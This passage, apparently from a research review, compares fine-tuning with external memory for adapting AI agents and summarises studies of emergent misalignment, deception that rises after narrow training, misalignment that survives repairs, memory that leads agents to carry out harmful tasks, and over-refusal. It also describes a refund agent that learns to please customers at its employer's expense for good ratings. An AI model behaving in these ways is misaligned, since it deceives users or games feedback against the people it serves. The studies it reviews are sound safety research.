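so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Part of Ministral's shift may be ordinary damage, since it also lost 6.7 points on capability tests. Qwen's unusual architecture left much of the network outside the reach of the LoRA training, which may explain its result.

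These figures make the effect look much more common in small models than Schreiber and Goldstein found. The choice of data probably explains some of the gap. Insecure code was a weak trigger in this study too, and it produced no misaligned answers on the eight questions that most earlier studies used. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted. Qi and colleagues found that harmless data can weaken refusals, but these controls give no sign that it causes emergent misalignment.

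The most consistent change was a rise in deception, which occurred in all eight models and was the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B barely changed overall, with an average shift of 0.079, but its deception score shifted by 0.425. The models already scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on deception before training, so the absolute rise was smaller than the shift. From a starting rate of 0.60, a shift of 0.425 means a rise to 0.77. An airline could unknowingly train on data of this kind if its transcripts showed staff misleading customers about their rights.

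### Repairs that leave something behind

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma3-4B, a model that reads images as well as text, on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then tested it on 250 questions about unrelated images and 150 text-only prompts. Another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

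| Model | Score with images | Score with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.37 | – |
| Fine-tuned, small LoRA (rank 8) | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| Fine-tuned, large LoRA (rank 128) | 70.71 | 41.19 |
| Rank 128, then trained on harmless data | 40.79 | – |
| Rank 128, with internal activity adjusted | 50.36 | – |

The rank-8 model would have passed a text-only safety test. Neither repair came close to restoring the original behaviour. Gulati and Raval also report 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a rank-128 model trained on data that was only 10 per cent harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. They argue that the misalignment occupies few dimensions, because ten components explain 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activity. But they measured all of the model's activity rather than how it differed from the original model's, so the figure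 may be weak evidence about misalignment in particular. The training data were deliberately harmful, and the models only answered questions, although Gulati and Raval call them agents.

The gap between images and text may be an example of what Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in language models (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). They tested three common remedies: diluting bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and adding a training prompt that presents the bad behaviour as something the user wants. All three largely removed misaligned answers from standard tests, but the misalignment often returned when a question shared features with the bad training data. They trained one GPT-4o model on recipes, 20 per cent of them harmful, with the harmful ones all for fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the neutral versions of the test questions, but when a user mentioned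 being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

The remaining misalignment varied widely. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 per cent of plain questions and 22.3 per cent of questions in a coding format. After training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of questions in the coding format.

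Training a model on examples it wrote itself (on-policy data) reduces other kinds of forgetting, but it helped only partly here. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that requested them. When they tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training examples, and 21.6 per cent if another model had. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

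### Caution that survived later training

Training for helpfulness does not always undo safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) scored agents separately for safety and helpfulness on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

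Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Persistence averaged 0.84, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. A model would have a persistence of 0.84 if it scored 2.5 out of 3 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. When helpfulness training came first, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

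Several differences could explain why this result is so much better than the loss of refusals in chat models. Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate, so safety here means checking before acting, and refusing can be dangerous if the request is to send a fire engine. All four models were unsafe on these tasks to begin with, so Plaut tested whether newly taught caution survived rather than the developers' original safety training. Both rounds of training also used the same set of tasks, whereas Alpaca has little to do with the requests a model should refuse. Finally, Plaut used LoRA and DPO, and DPO did much less damage than SFT in Thede and colleagues' comparison.

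Plaut does not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective. Across all the training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful. The training data included agents that did well on both, usually by gathering information before they acted, but none of the trained models learned to do the same.

### Harmless records, riskier actions

An agent with fixed weights keeps its safety training, but what it reads can still change how it acts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using the stored routines of Agent Workflow Memory and the written lessons of ReasoningBank. The agents built up their memories on harmless tasks only, and the researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful ones. The table shows these rates, in per cent, for five of the seven models with Agent Workflow Memory.

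| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Harmful household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, though by only 1.8 to 6.7 points on the third, another set of web tasks. The browser benchmark has 100 tasks, so Claude's increase there amounts to six tasks. The consistent rise across models is more convincing than any single figure.

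Records of completed tasks describe how to do things but seldom include reasons to stop. In one household example, the agent is told to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The lessons ReasoningBank retrieved advised it to concentrate on the objects the task requires, to find the object before using it, and not to worry about unnecessary steps. This advice is sensible for ordinary chores but doesn't mention water and electricity. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe.

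When annotators examined cases where memory had made a safe response unsafe, they mostly blamed such general procedures, or actions that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another. But in 39 per cent of Claude's household cases, the memory had mainly helped the agent to produce a plan in the right format, so some of what had looked like caution was an inability to format a plan correctly.

To test whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with an equal length of extra instructions. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful browser tasks with no memory, 51 per cent with ReasoningBank and 38 per cent with the longer instructions. Length alone therefore does not explain the increase, but the extra text elaborated the agent's instructions and constraints, which may have encouraged caution. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*,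 by the same group, had found that replacing ReasoningBank's lessons with nonsense made little difference to performance. Repeating that test on harmful tasks would show whether the content of the lessons leads an agent to act or whether any block of advice does.

An agent in use will also receive harmful requests, and its memory can store how it responded. Adding records of refusals to GPT-4o's memory largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often.

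### One refund and a good rating

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger loss in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds writing down strategies for fixing software bugs. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. It fully carried out 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent, so it often failed to produce working harmful code even when it did not refuse.

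They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to study how a memory can teach an agent to please customers at its employer's expense. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its conduct on test requests suddenly got much worse. This is a single simulation with ten test requests, but an airline's refund agent could easily receive the same kind of feedback.

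In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave seven models a new case where the shortcut would be wrong. In one case, a medical agent that had learned to reassure patients recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Because the researchers designed the experiences to mislead, the result shows how easily a memory can mislead an agent, not how often this would happen in practice.

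Shao and colleagues also tested weight changes. Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. One computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. When the researchers tracked a model's safety during training, it declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent's safety dropped suddenly.

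### Size, persistence and repair

None of these studies compared both kinds of adaptation on the same model with the same safety test, so their results do not establish which does more damage, and the ranges they report overlap. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 26 points in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Harmless memories raised the rate of harmful actions by 2 to 14 points in the Agent Workflow Memory tests and by 20 in the coding agent. The most extreme changes of character came from fine-tuning on harmful data. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which bad medical or security advice in the context, without any change to the weights, produced misaligned answers 2 to 17 per cent of the time, so keeping the weights fixed does not rule out emergent misalignment.

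The damage lasted under both approaches. With ReasoningBank, none of the seven models returned to its original level of safety as the memory grew. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe actions rose from about 52 to 55 per cent and did not fall back. There is no reason to expect a fine-tuned model to recover on its own, and as the recipe experiment showed, ordinary tests may not reveal its bad behaviour.

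Attempts to repair the damage had limited success under both approaches. One self-trained model gave safe responses to 59.5 per cent of test prompts, and further safety training raised this only to 62.75 per cent. Instructing the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below its original 99.4 per cent. Memory does have the advantage that this instruction takes almost no effort to add and needs no training.

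Only an external memory allows a single bad entry to be deleted. This would help with the unreasonable refund, where the agent learned the wrong lesson from one record. It would not help much with the household robot or the browser agent, because each of their records was harmless and the danger came from accumulated advice about getting things done.

The airline can test each version of a fine-tuned model before any customer uses it, because the model changes only when the airline trains it. A memory that updates after every conversation can change the agent's behaviour between one customer and the next. To get the same protection, the airline would have to hold back new records until the agent had passed its safety tests with those records in memory.

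## Which approach does better under the same conditions?

None of the safety studies tried both approaches on the same model, and performance comparisons often have the same weakness. In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran four agents through six program-generated text games that the models could not have known from training. The agent that kept its whole history in its context completed 47.7 per cent of the main quest stages on average, compared with 30.0 per cent for one that retrieved past steps from a store, 24.1 per cent for one that kept only its most recent steps, and 19.3 per cent for one that fine-tuned itself on its own experience. However, the first three agents ran on GPT-5 and the fine-tuned one ran on Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, so the results are not clear evidence that memory works better.

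For one of the games, Zhang and colleagues also gave every agent Qwen3-4B. A fine-tuned agent that also kept its recent steps in context made the most progress, completing 7 of 17 stages. The agent with its whole history in context completed none, although with GPT-5 it had finished the same game in 192 steps. The fine-tuned agents also got worse at answering questions about the game's world, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to forgetting. This decline was not visible in their progress through the game. By the end, the full-history agent answered none of these questions correctly, probably because the small model could not handle such a long context.

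### What a fair comparison needs

An airline comparing the two approaches for its refund agent would start both versions from the same base model and give them the same past conversations, with the same feedback on each. The feedback matters because written comments contain more information than a score, an advantage that GEPA had over GRPO. Giving both versions similar resources is harder, since fine-tuning uses them for training steps and memory uses them for extra model calls. Both methods also need careful configuration, because a method with carefully chosen settings will usually beat one with default settings.

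Both versions then need the same tests, which should cover unfamiliar tasks and abilities unrelated to refunds. EvoPathBench compared written skills with SFT on the same small models, but only on trading scores.

The airline should also test a version with neither fine-tuning nor external memory. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compares memory methods on five benchmarks of mathematics, exam questions and code, using the same answering model throughout. With several of the methods, the model did worse than it did with no memory, which a ranking of only the memory methods would not have shown.

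The tasks must give the agent something to learn. Many benchmarks consist of questions about a finished log of conversations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that such benchmarks test whether an agent can use a history, but usually cannot show whether the agent gained a new capability during the test.

### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, meets more of these conditions than most comparisons. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning switched off. Each method works through a series of stages. After each stage, the researchers test the method on every stage, including later ones, and compare the results with the base model's.

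| Method | What carries over to the next stage | Base model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A rewritten prompt | Fixed |
| ACE | A playbook | Fixed |
| SFT | The trained model | Change |
| SDFT | The trained model, which also becomes the next teacher | Change |
| GRPO | The trained model | Change |
| SDPO | The trained model, which also generates the next training pairs | Change |
| Cartridges | Nothing, but each new cartridge covers the material from all stages so far | Fixed |
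| In-place test-time training | A model with some further training | Change |

A cartridge is a trained substitute for a long text. When a model reads, it stores lists of numbers, called a key–value cache, which it uses as it writes. Cartridges trains a much smaller cache directly. The model first writes thousands of questions and answers about the text. Training then adjusts the small cache, but not the model's weights, until the model responds with the cache much as it would with the text.

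In-place test-time training updates some of the weights in a few layers as the model reads a long input, so that the model retains what it has read. It discards these updates before the next input. In the study, the model also trains for 50 steps on the accumulated text between stages.

In this study, SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring attempts to its lower-scoring ones. The method of the same name that the paper cites uses self-distillation instead, so these results may not apply to it.

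The researchers fixed the budget for each stage within each benchmark, but other conditions differed. For the four methods that train the whole model, a stage was one pass through 500 examples, or about 16 weight updates. On the unrelated tasks, SFT used a tenth of the other three methods' learning rate, because it trained on very short answers and the model collapsed at the higher rate. With so few updates at so low a rate, SFT's results here are weak evidence about what fuller supervised training could do. Cartridges had access to data from earlier stages, which helps prevent forgetting, while GEPA and ACE did not. The prompt methods ran on models hosted by outside services, and it is unclear whether a stronger model helped write the prompts.

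### Unrelated tasks in sequence

In the first experiment, the model learned to choose tools, then to answer numerical questions about company finances, and then biology questions. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage but fell almost back to the base model's level by the end of the biology stage. ACE followed a similar pattern but was slightly more stable. SDPO finished above the base model on finance and biology, and SDFT was the only method to finish at or above it on all three tasks. Cartridges and in-place test-time training mostly stayed flat or declined.

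GEPA's loss on finance may come mostly from answer formatting. Finance answers go in a box, biology answers go between a pair of tags, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. GEPA had rewritten its one prompt to do well on biology, so the model may have worked out the finance answers correctly but put them between tags. The paper gives no separate scores for content and format, so this is a guess.

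Whatever the cause, loading the saved finance prompt would reverse the loss, just as reloading saved weights or a separate finance LoRA would after fine-tuning. Both approaches need a way to recognise a finance question and load the right version. The study instead uses one prompt or one set of weights for everything. This is a reasonable test for an agent that receives mixed requests without labels, but a harsh one for an airline that already knows which department a customer has contacted.

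The tests were small, with 50 questions on tools, 128 on finance and 68 on biology. The researchers also carried forward the checkpoint that had scored best on the current task, which can make learning look more reliable than it is. GEPA's scores rose and fell too much for either problem to explain, but SDFT's narrow success on tool use is less certain.

### Facts that change

The second experiment compared four copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers extracted facts that had changed from one copy to the next, such as the list of places twinned with São Paulo, and trained the model on 500 of them at each of three stages. They also tested it on 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout, such as where a person had died, because an ideal method would learn the changes without affecting what the model already knew.

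GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. It averaged 1.6 points above the base model on changed facts, with a gain of 6.2 points at the second stage, and did not lose stable facts as it learned.

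The model knew the stable facts from its original training, and GEPA never changed its weights. The researchers attribute GEPA's losses to stable entries being overwritten in the prompt, but more likely the new prompt made the model worse at recalling what it still knew. If so, removing the prompt would restore its recall of those facts.

Both sets of figures are uncertain. GEPA's drop of 0.06 is three facts out of 50. GEPA also optimised its prompt against a validation set that contained changed facts. If its reported score comes from those same facts, it had an advantage that the weight updates lacked.

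A second version of the experiment, in the paper's appendix, undermines the result for SDFT. Many differences between copies of Wikipedia are only changes in formatting or wording, so the researchers removed these. They also rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT and SDPO then kept stable facts about as well as the base model did, but SDFT learned almost nothing new. The researchers single out only SDPO and GRPO for learning changed facts. Both scored about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the base model.

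SDFT therefore seems slow to learn changed facts, but the evidence that it damages stable ones is weak. The slowness may come partly from the study's altered version of the method, which pulls the model towards what it had learned before the fact changed. Shenfeld and colleagues' original version did teach a model about recent disasters.

The experiment also leaves out the simplest memory for this job, a searchable store that holds the current version of each fact. Few developers would try to fit hundreds of updates into one prompt. A store would have its own trouble with outdated entries, but an agent using one could probably answer many of these questions by looking up the relevant fact.

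### Weak signals in company reports

In the third experiment, the model read a company's annual report to US regulators and predicted whether the company's share price would be higher or lower 30 days later. It trained on reports from one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. A report contains very little information about the next month's price, and that information may be useful in one year and misleading in another. The base model was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

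SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent on past years but rose to about 62 per cent by the end on years it had not yet trained on. Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 per cent on both. GRPO got worse on both because it reinforces any attempt that earns a reward, and here a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good reading of the report. ACE improved on past years but not on future ones. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice about financial analysis. The researchers found that simply reading only certain sections of each report would have made money before the pandemic, and that GEPA's optimised prompts reduced that profit.

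The researchers conclude that distillation transfers to future years but prompts do not. The evidence is thin because each year had only 50 test reports. The last stage that tested future predictions covered only 2020, so a score of 62 per cent would mean 31 correct answers out of 50. Guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, and eight methods each had several chances to do so. Share prices also fell sharply in early 2020, when many companies file their reports, so a model that had only learned to answer "down" more often could have scored well.

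Cartridges was the most stable method in the experiment and leaves the model's weights fixed, so even if this result is taken at face value, it does not favour weight updates over memory. SDFT and Cartridges both learn from a model's full probabilities over possible replies instead of from a single right answer, which may make them less sensitive to noisy labels.

### Chains of web tasks

Only the fourth experiment tests agents that act. An agent works in a copy of Gmail through a chain of tasks, each of which depends on the one before. For example, it might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email. A program checks the state of the app after every step, and the chain succeeds only if every step does.

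| Chain length | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with playbook | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 32.4% | 46.5% | 0% | 40.0% |
| 5 steps | – | – | 0% | 20.0% |
| 10 steps | – | – | 0% | 6.7% |

The playbook, built with ACE, helped the 32-billion-parameter model at every chain length, though the paper gives the model's scores on longer chains only as a graph. These results don't show which method is better. SFT made the larger improvement, but it started from a smaller model that had failed every chain of three steps or more. It also used far more data. For three-step chains, the smaller model trained on 1,224 successful attempts written by the 32-billion-parameter model, while the playbook came from about 25 to 30 chains that the agent had attempted itself.

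After SFT, the small model scored 40.0 per cent on three-step chains, compared with 32.4 per cent for its teacher without a playbook. This could be because the small model trained only on the teacher's successes. It could also be because some tasks appeared in both training and testing, since the researchers split the data by attempt, not by task. The playbook had no separate test set either, so some of the gain from each method may come from familiar tasks. The researchers did not test whether either agent had become worse at anything else.

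### One prompt is not a case bank

From all four experiments, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most situations, which "call[s] for actual learning" in the weights. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because none of the eight methods tested keeps separate records and retrieves only those relevant to the question. GEPA and ACE each carry one document from stage to stage, and the model reads all of it before every question. Memento or ReasoningBank could have shown the model finance lessons for a finance question and left out the biology lessons. The study did not test whether they would have found the right lessons, and useful entries often fail to reach the model.

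The choice of model also affects both approaches. A small model without extended reasoning is likely to get less from written advice than a large one, as happened in the text games. SDFT depends on how well a model learns from its context, so it might also work better with a larger model. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) reached a result more favourable to memory in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They studied agents that work repeatedly in the same environment, such as a code repository or a database. Every agent received the same series of tasks, attempted each one before learning from it, and learned only from its own attempts and the environment's responses. Keeping past experience in context raised average success from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent, more than either GRPO or self-distillation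 achieved alone.

The 49.4 per cent comes from the best of the policies they tried for choosing what to keep, and it measures success inside those environments, not effects on other abilities. Still, this is the closest match to the refund agent's situation. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ in how closely they are related. In a single code repository, what an agent learns from one task is likely to help with the next. In the July experiments on unrelated tasks, notes about company finances were useless for biology and may have got in the way.

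### Does a memory system beat plain history?

A fair comparison also depends on which memory method is compared with training, and the most elaborate one may not be the best. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested several on six kinds of work, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. (It shares the short name CL-Bench with a separate benchmark on learning from context.) In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

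For such a task to test learning, the agent must start well below the best possible score, the questions must share some hidden structure, and early attempts must reveal enough of that structure to help with later ones. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task.

To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question. They then calculate

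normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Suppose an agent needs 9 of its 15 queries when it starts fresh and 6 when it can use its experience. Its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The maximum reward is 1, so its gain is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33 per cent. A stronger model that needs 6 queries either way also gets a reward of 0.6, but its gain is zero.

The simplest method keeps the full history in the model's context. The others include a notepad that the model rewrites as it works, the retrieval system Mem0, the ACE playbook, and two commercial coding agents that summarise long conversations automatically. The table gives the normalised gain, in per cent, for each model that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one method.

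| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but their results only partly support this. Plain history outperformed ACE, and it outperformed the notepad with two of the three models. Mem0 matched plain history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad scored higher with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the margins of error overlap. A safer reading is that a memory system should not be assumed to outperform plain history without a direct comparison, which many papers do not include.

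Gain can also overstate how well a memory system works. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad's gain was 18.2 per cent, not far below the 25.4 per cent for full history. On a second measure, which compares every agent's reward with the same outside reference, the notepad scored only 3.5 per cent and full history 22.3 per cent. An agent that does badly from a fresh start has more room to improve, so a poor design can produce a decent gain even if the agent still performs badly.

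The benchmark also separates gains on the first question after the environment changes from gains made later, once the agent has had feedback on the new version. Almost all of ACE's gains came later. Its playbook helped when the agent kept meeting the same version of a task but carried over very little to the next version, so the agent over-specialised even though its weights never changed.

Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, so their results don't show whether memory or fine-tuning does better. Their sequences are also only tens of questions long. An agent that runs for months will eventually have more history than fits in its context, and will need some way to choose what to include.

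### A lifelong benchmark that favours memory

Ding and colleagues' survey of persistent agents cites a lifelong benchmark as showing that non-parametric memory outperforms weight updates and that forgetting grows as interactions get longer. The survey correctly reports the conclusion of the benchmark paper, *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), but the experiment tests something much narrower than an agent's ability to learn.

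Fan and colleagues gave models a play one episode at a time and asked factual questions from the point of view of its characters. One script was *Hamlet* with the names changed, and another was newly written by a language model. They compared four ways for Llama 3.1 8B to retain earlier episodes. Two put text in the context, either the full episodes or a summary. The other two stored the episodes in the model, with LoRA or with knowledge editing, which makes targeted changes intended to add particular facts. These are the average scores for *Hamlet*, out of 100:

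| Method | The character's own identity | Past events | Changing relationships | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full episodes in context | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 58.0 |
| Summary in context | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| LoRA | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| Knowledge editing | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |

Putting text in the context worked better than LoRA fine-tuning on every kind of question, but the overall column exaggerates the difference. LoRA trailed the full episodes by about 5 points each on identity and past events and by 21 on relationships, yet by 32 overall. No weighting of the three kinds of question can produce both overall scores, 25.6 for LoRA and 58.0 for full episodes, so the overall column must measure something else or contain an error.

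Text has an expected advantage in this test because the model with the full episodes can look up the answer, while the LoRA model has to recall it. The benchmark doesn't require an agent to choose actions, use tools or improve with practice. Scores generally fell as the story went on with every method, including memory, and fell most steeply with knowledge editing. The result is good evidence for keeping a customer's past messages as text, but weak evidence about how an agent should learn to handle refunds.

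### Which conditions favour which method

The best method depends on what the agent has to learn and how closely later tasks resemble earlier ones. The table shows which method each set of conditions favours and the main reason for doubt.

| Conditions | Method favoured | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tasks in one environment (Mirtaheri and colleagues) | Past experience kept in context | Measures success only in that environment |
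| Tens of related tasks, with a strong model (Asawa and colleagues) | Full history, or a memory system that can match it | No weight updates tested |
| Exact recall of earlier events (Fan and colleagues) | Full text in context | Tests recall of a story, not action |
| A long game, with a model too small to use a long context (Zhang and colleagues) | SFT, with recent steps in context | One game, and knowledge of its world declined |
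| Unrelated tasks that one prompt or one set of weights must handle (*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*) | SDFT | No retrieved memory tested |
| Changed facts, with stable ones preserved (same study) | GRPO | Small gains, and no searchable store tested |
| Weak and noisy signals (same study) | SDFT or Cartridges | Too few test reports to rule out chance |
| Chains of web actions (same study) | Undecided, since a playbook and SFT both helped | Different models and amounts of data |

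## What does each approach cost?

An airline pays most of the cost of fine-tuning an agent before deploying it, and most of the cost of external memory while the agent is in use. Which approach is cheaper depends largely on how many requests the agent handles before the airline has to update it again.

### The bill for changing the weights

SFT needs good examples. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends three minutes checking each of 1,000 refund transcripts, the airline spends $1,500 before training starts. RL replaces the transcripts with trial conversations, which need a simulated customer and a working copy of the reservations system. RL can take tens of thousands of attempts, as it did in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of RL with GEPA.

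Training also needs far more accelerator memory than running the model does. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, and a common setup takes 16 bytes per weight:

| Held for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's average of past gradients | 4 |
| Adam's average of past squared gradients | 4 |

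Full training of a model with 8 billion weights needs 128 GB, or 16 bytes per weight, while holding the weights alone at 16 bits takes 16 GB. Training needs further memory for activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients, and this amount grows with the length of the conversations. Some setups need less memory. *ReLoRA* (2026) puts full fine-tuning of a model with 13 billion weights at about 100 GB, or roughly 8 bytes per weight.

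LoRA avoids most of this because only the added weights need gradients and Adam's averages. *Heirloom* (2026), which studies personalised models on phones, describes a rank-16 LoRA for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 17.4 million weights stored in a 35 MB file. At 16 bytes each, those weights take about 0.3 GB during training, on top of the 3.4 GB for the frozen model. Training all the model's weights would take 27 GB.

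LoRA cuts computation by only about a third, because every token still passes forward through the whole model and gradients still pass back through it. Activations take up nearly as much memory as in full fine-tuning, and LoRA doesn't reduce the need for examples, trial conversations or tests.

Computation can still be the smallest cost of fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, which rents out LoRA training, lists prices in *Models & Pricing* of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B and $32 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training on 10,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens three times uses 90 million tokens, which costs about $40 on the small model and $2,880 on the large one. With RL, customers also pay for the text the model writes during its attempts, at $0.60 per million tokens for the small model and $25 for the large one.

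Few developers get the result they want from one training run. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, SFT made the model collapse at a learning rate that suited other methods. Trying ten settings takes ten times as much computation as trying one, and every promising version needs regression tests that check for lost abilities as well as success on refunds. Serving several versions also requires more memory. Ten fully fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy 160 GB, whereas ten LoRAs can share one 16 GB base model. The airline still has to test and maintain all ten LoRAs.

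### When the base model is replaced

Many developers can't train the model they would most like to use. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can fine-tune them only if the company sells that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI scheduled the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned variants to shut down on October 23, 2026.

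A developer with an open model can keep running it indefinitely, but misses the improvements in newer ones. Services that rent out models stop offering older ones. Thinking Machines, for example, retired 19 models on one day in June 2026.

A LoRA trained for one base model doesn't usually work on another, because training fitted the addition BA to the old weights W. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that developers must retrain the LoRA or discard it, and that the original training data may no longer be available. *ReLoRA* argues that for a provider with thousands of LoRA-based services, even a moderate retraining cost for each one adds up to a large total at every upgrade. Sometimes the old addition doesn't even fit the new model's structure. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* describes, the new model has fewer layers, and three-quarters of them use a different attention design with different weight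 matrices.

There are shortcuts. If the old and new models have the same structure, a developer can subtract the old base weights from the old fine-tuned weights and add the difference to the new base:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that the result often performs about as well as the fine-tuned version of the new model, with no further training. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) prepares for the upgrade in advance by training additions meant to keep working when the base model changes. For models with different structures, *Cross-LoRA* aligns the main directions of the two models' weights and converts the LoRA without data or training. *Heirloom* instead trains the new model to learn from the old personalised one, so the phone does not have to keep the user's labelled history.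 The developer still has to test the converted model, because none of these methods guarantees that it will keep the old behaviour.

Written lessons can be moved to another model without conversion, although GEPA's prompts lost about a quarter of their benefit when moved. Learning new lessons can also be cheap. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* built a new library of them for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for about $8.

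### The bill for a memory

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured the cost of writing and reading a memory. It used Mem0 to extract facts from 500 conversation histories averaging 101,600 tokens each. The extraction processed 164 million tokens, more than three times the histories' combined length, and cost 4.35 cents per history with a small, cheap model. Indexing all 103,183 extracted records for search cost less than four cents in total, so rebuilding the index for a new search component would cost almost nothing.

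Each question then cost 0.13 cents with about 1,000 tokens of retrieved facts, compared with 2.93 cents for giving the same answering model the full history. But on the same benchmark, LongMemEval, the model answered only 49.0 per cent of questions correctly with retrieved facts, compared with 82.4 per cent with the full history. For a company that has to correct the extra mistakes, the cost of doing so could easily cancel out the savings.

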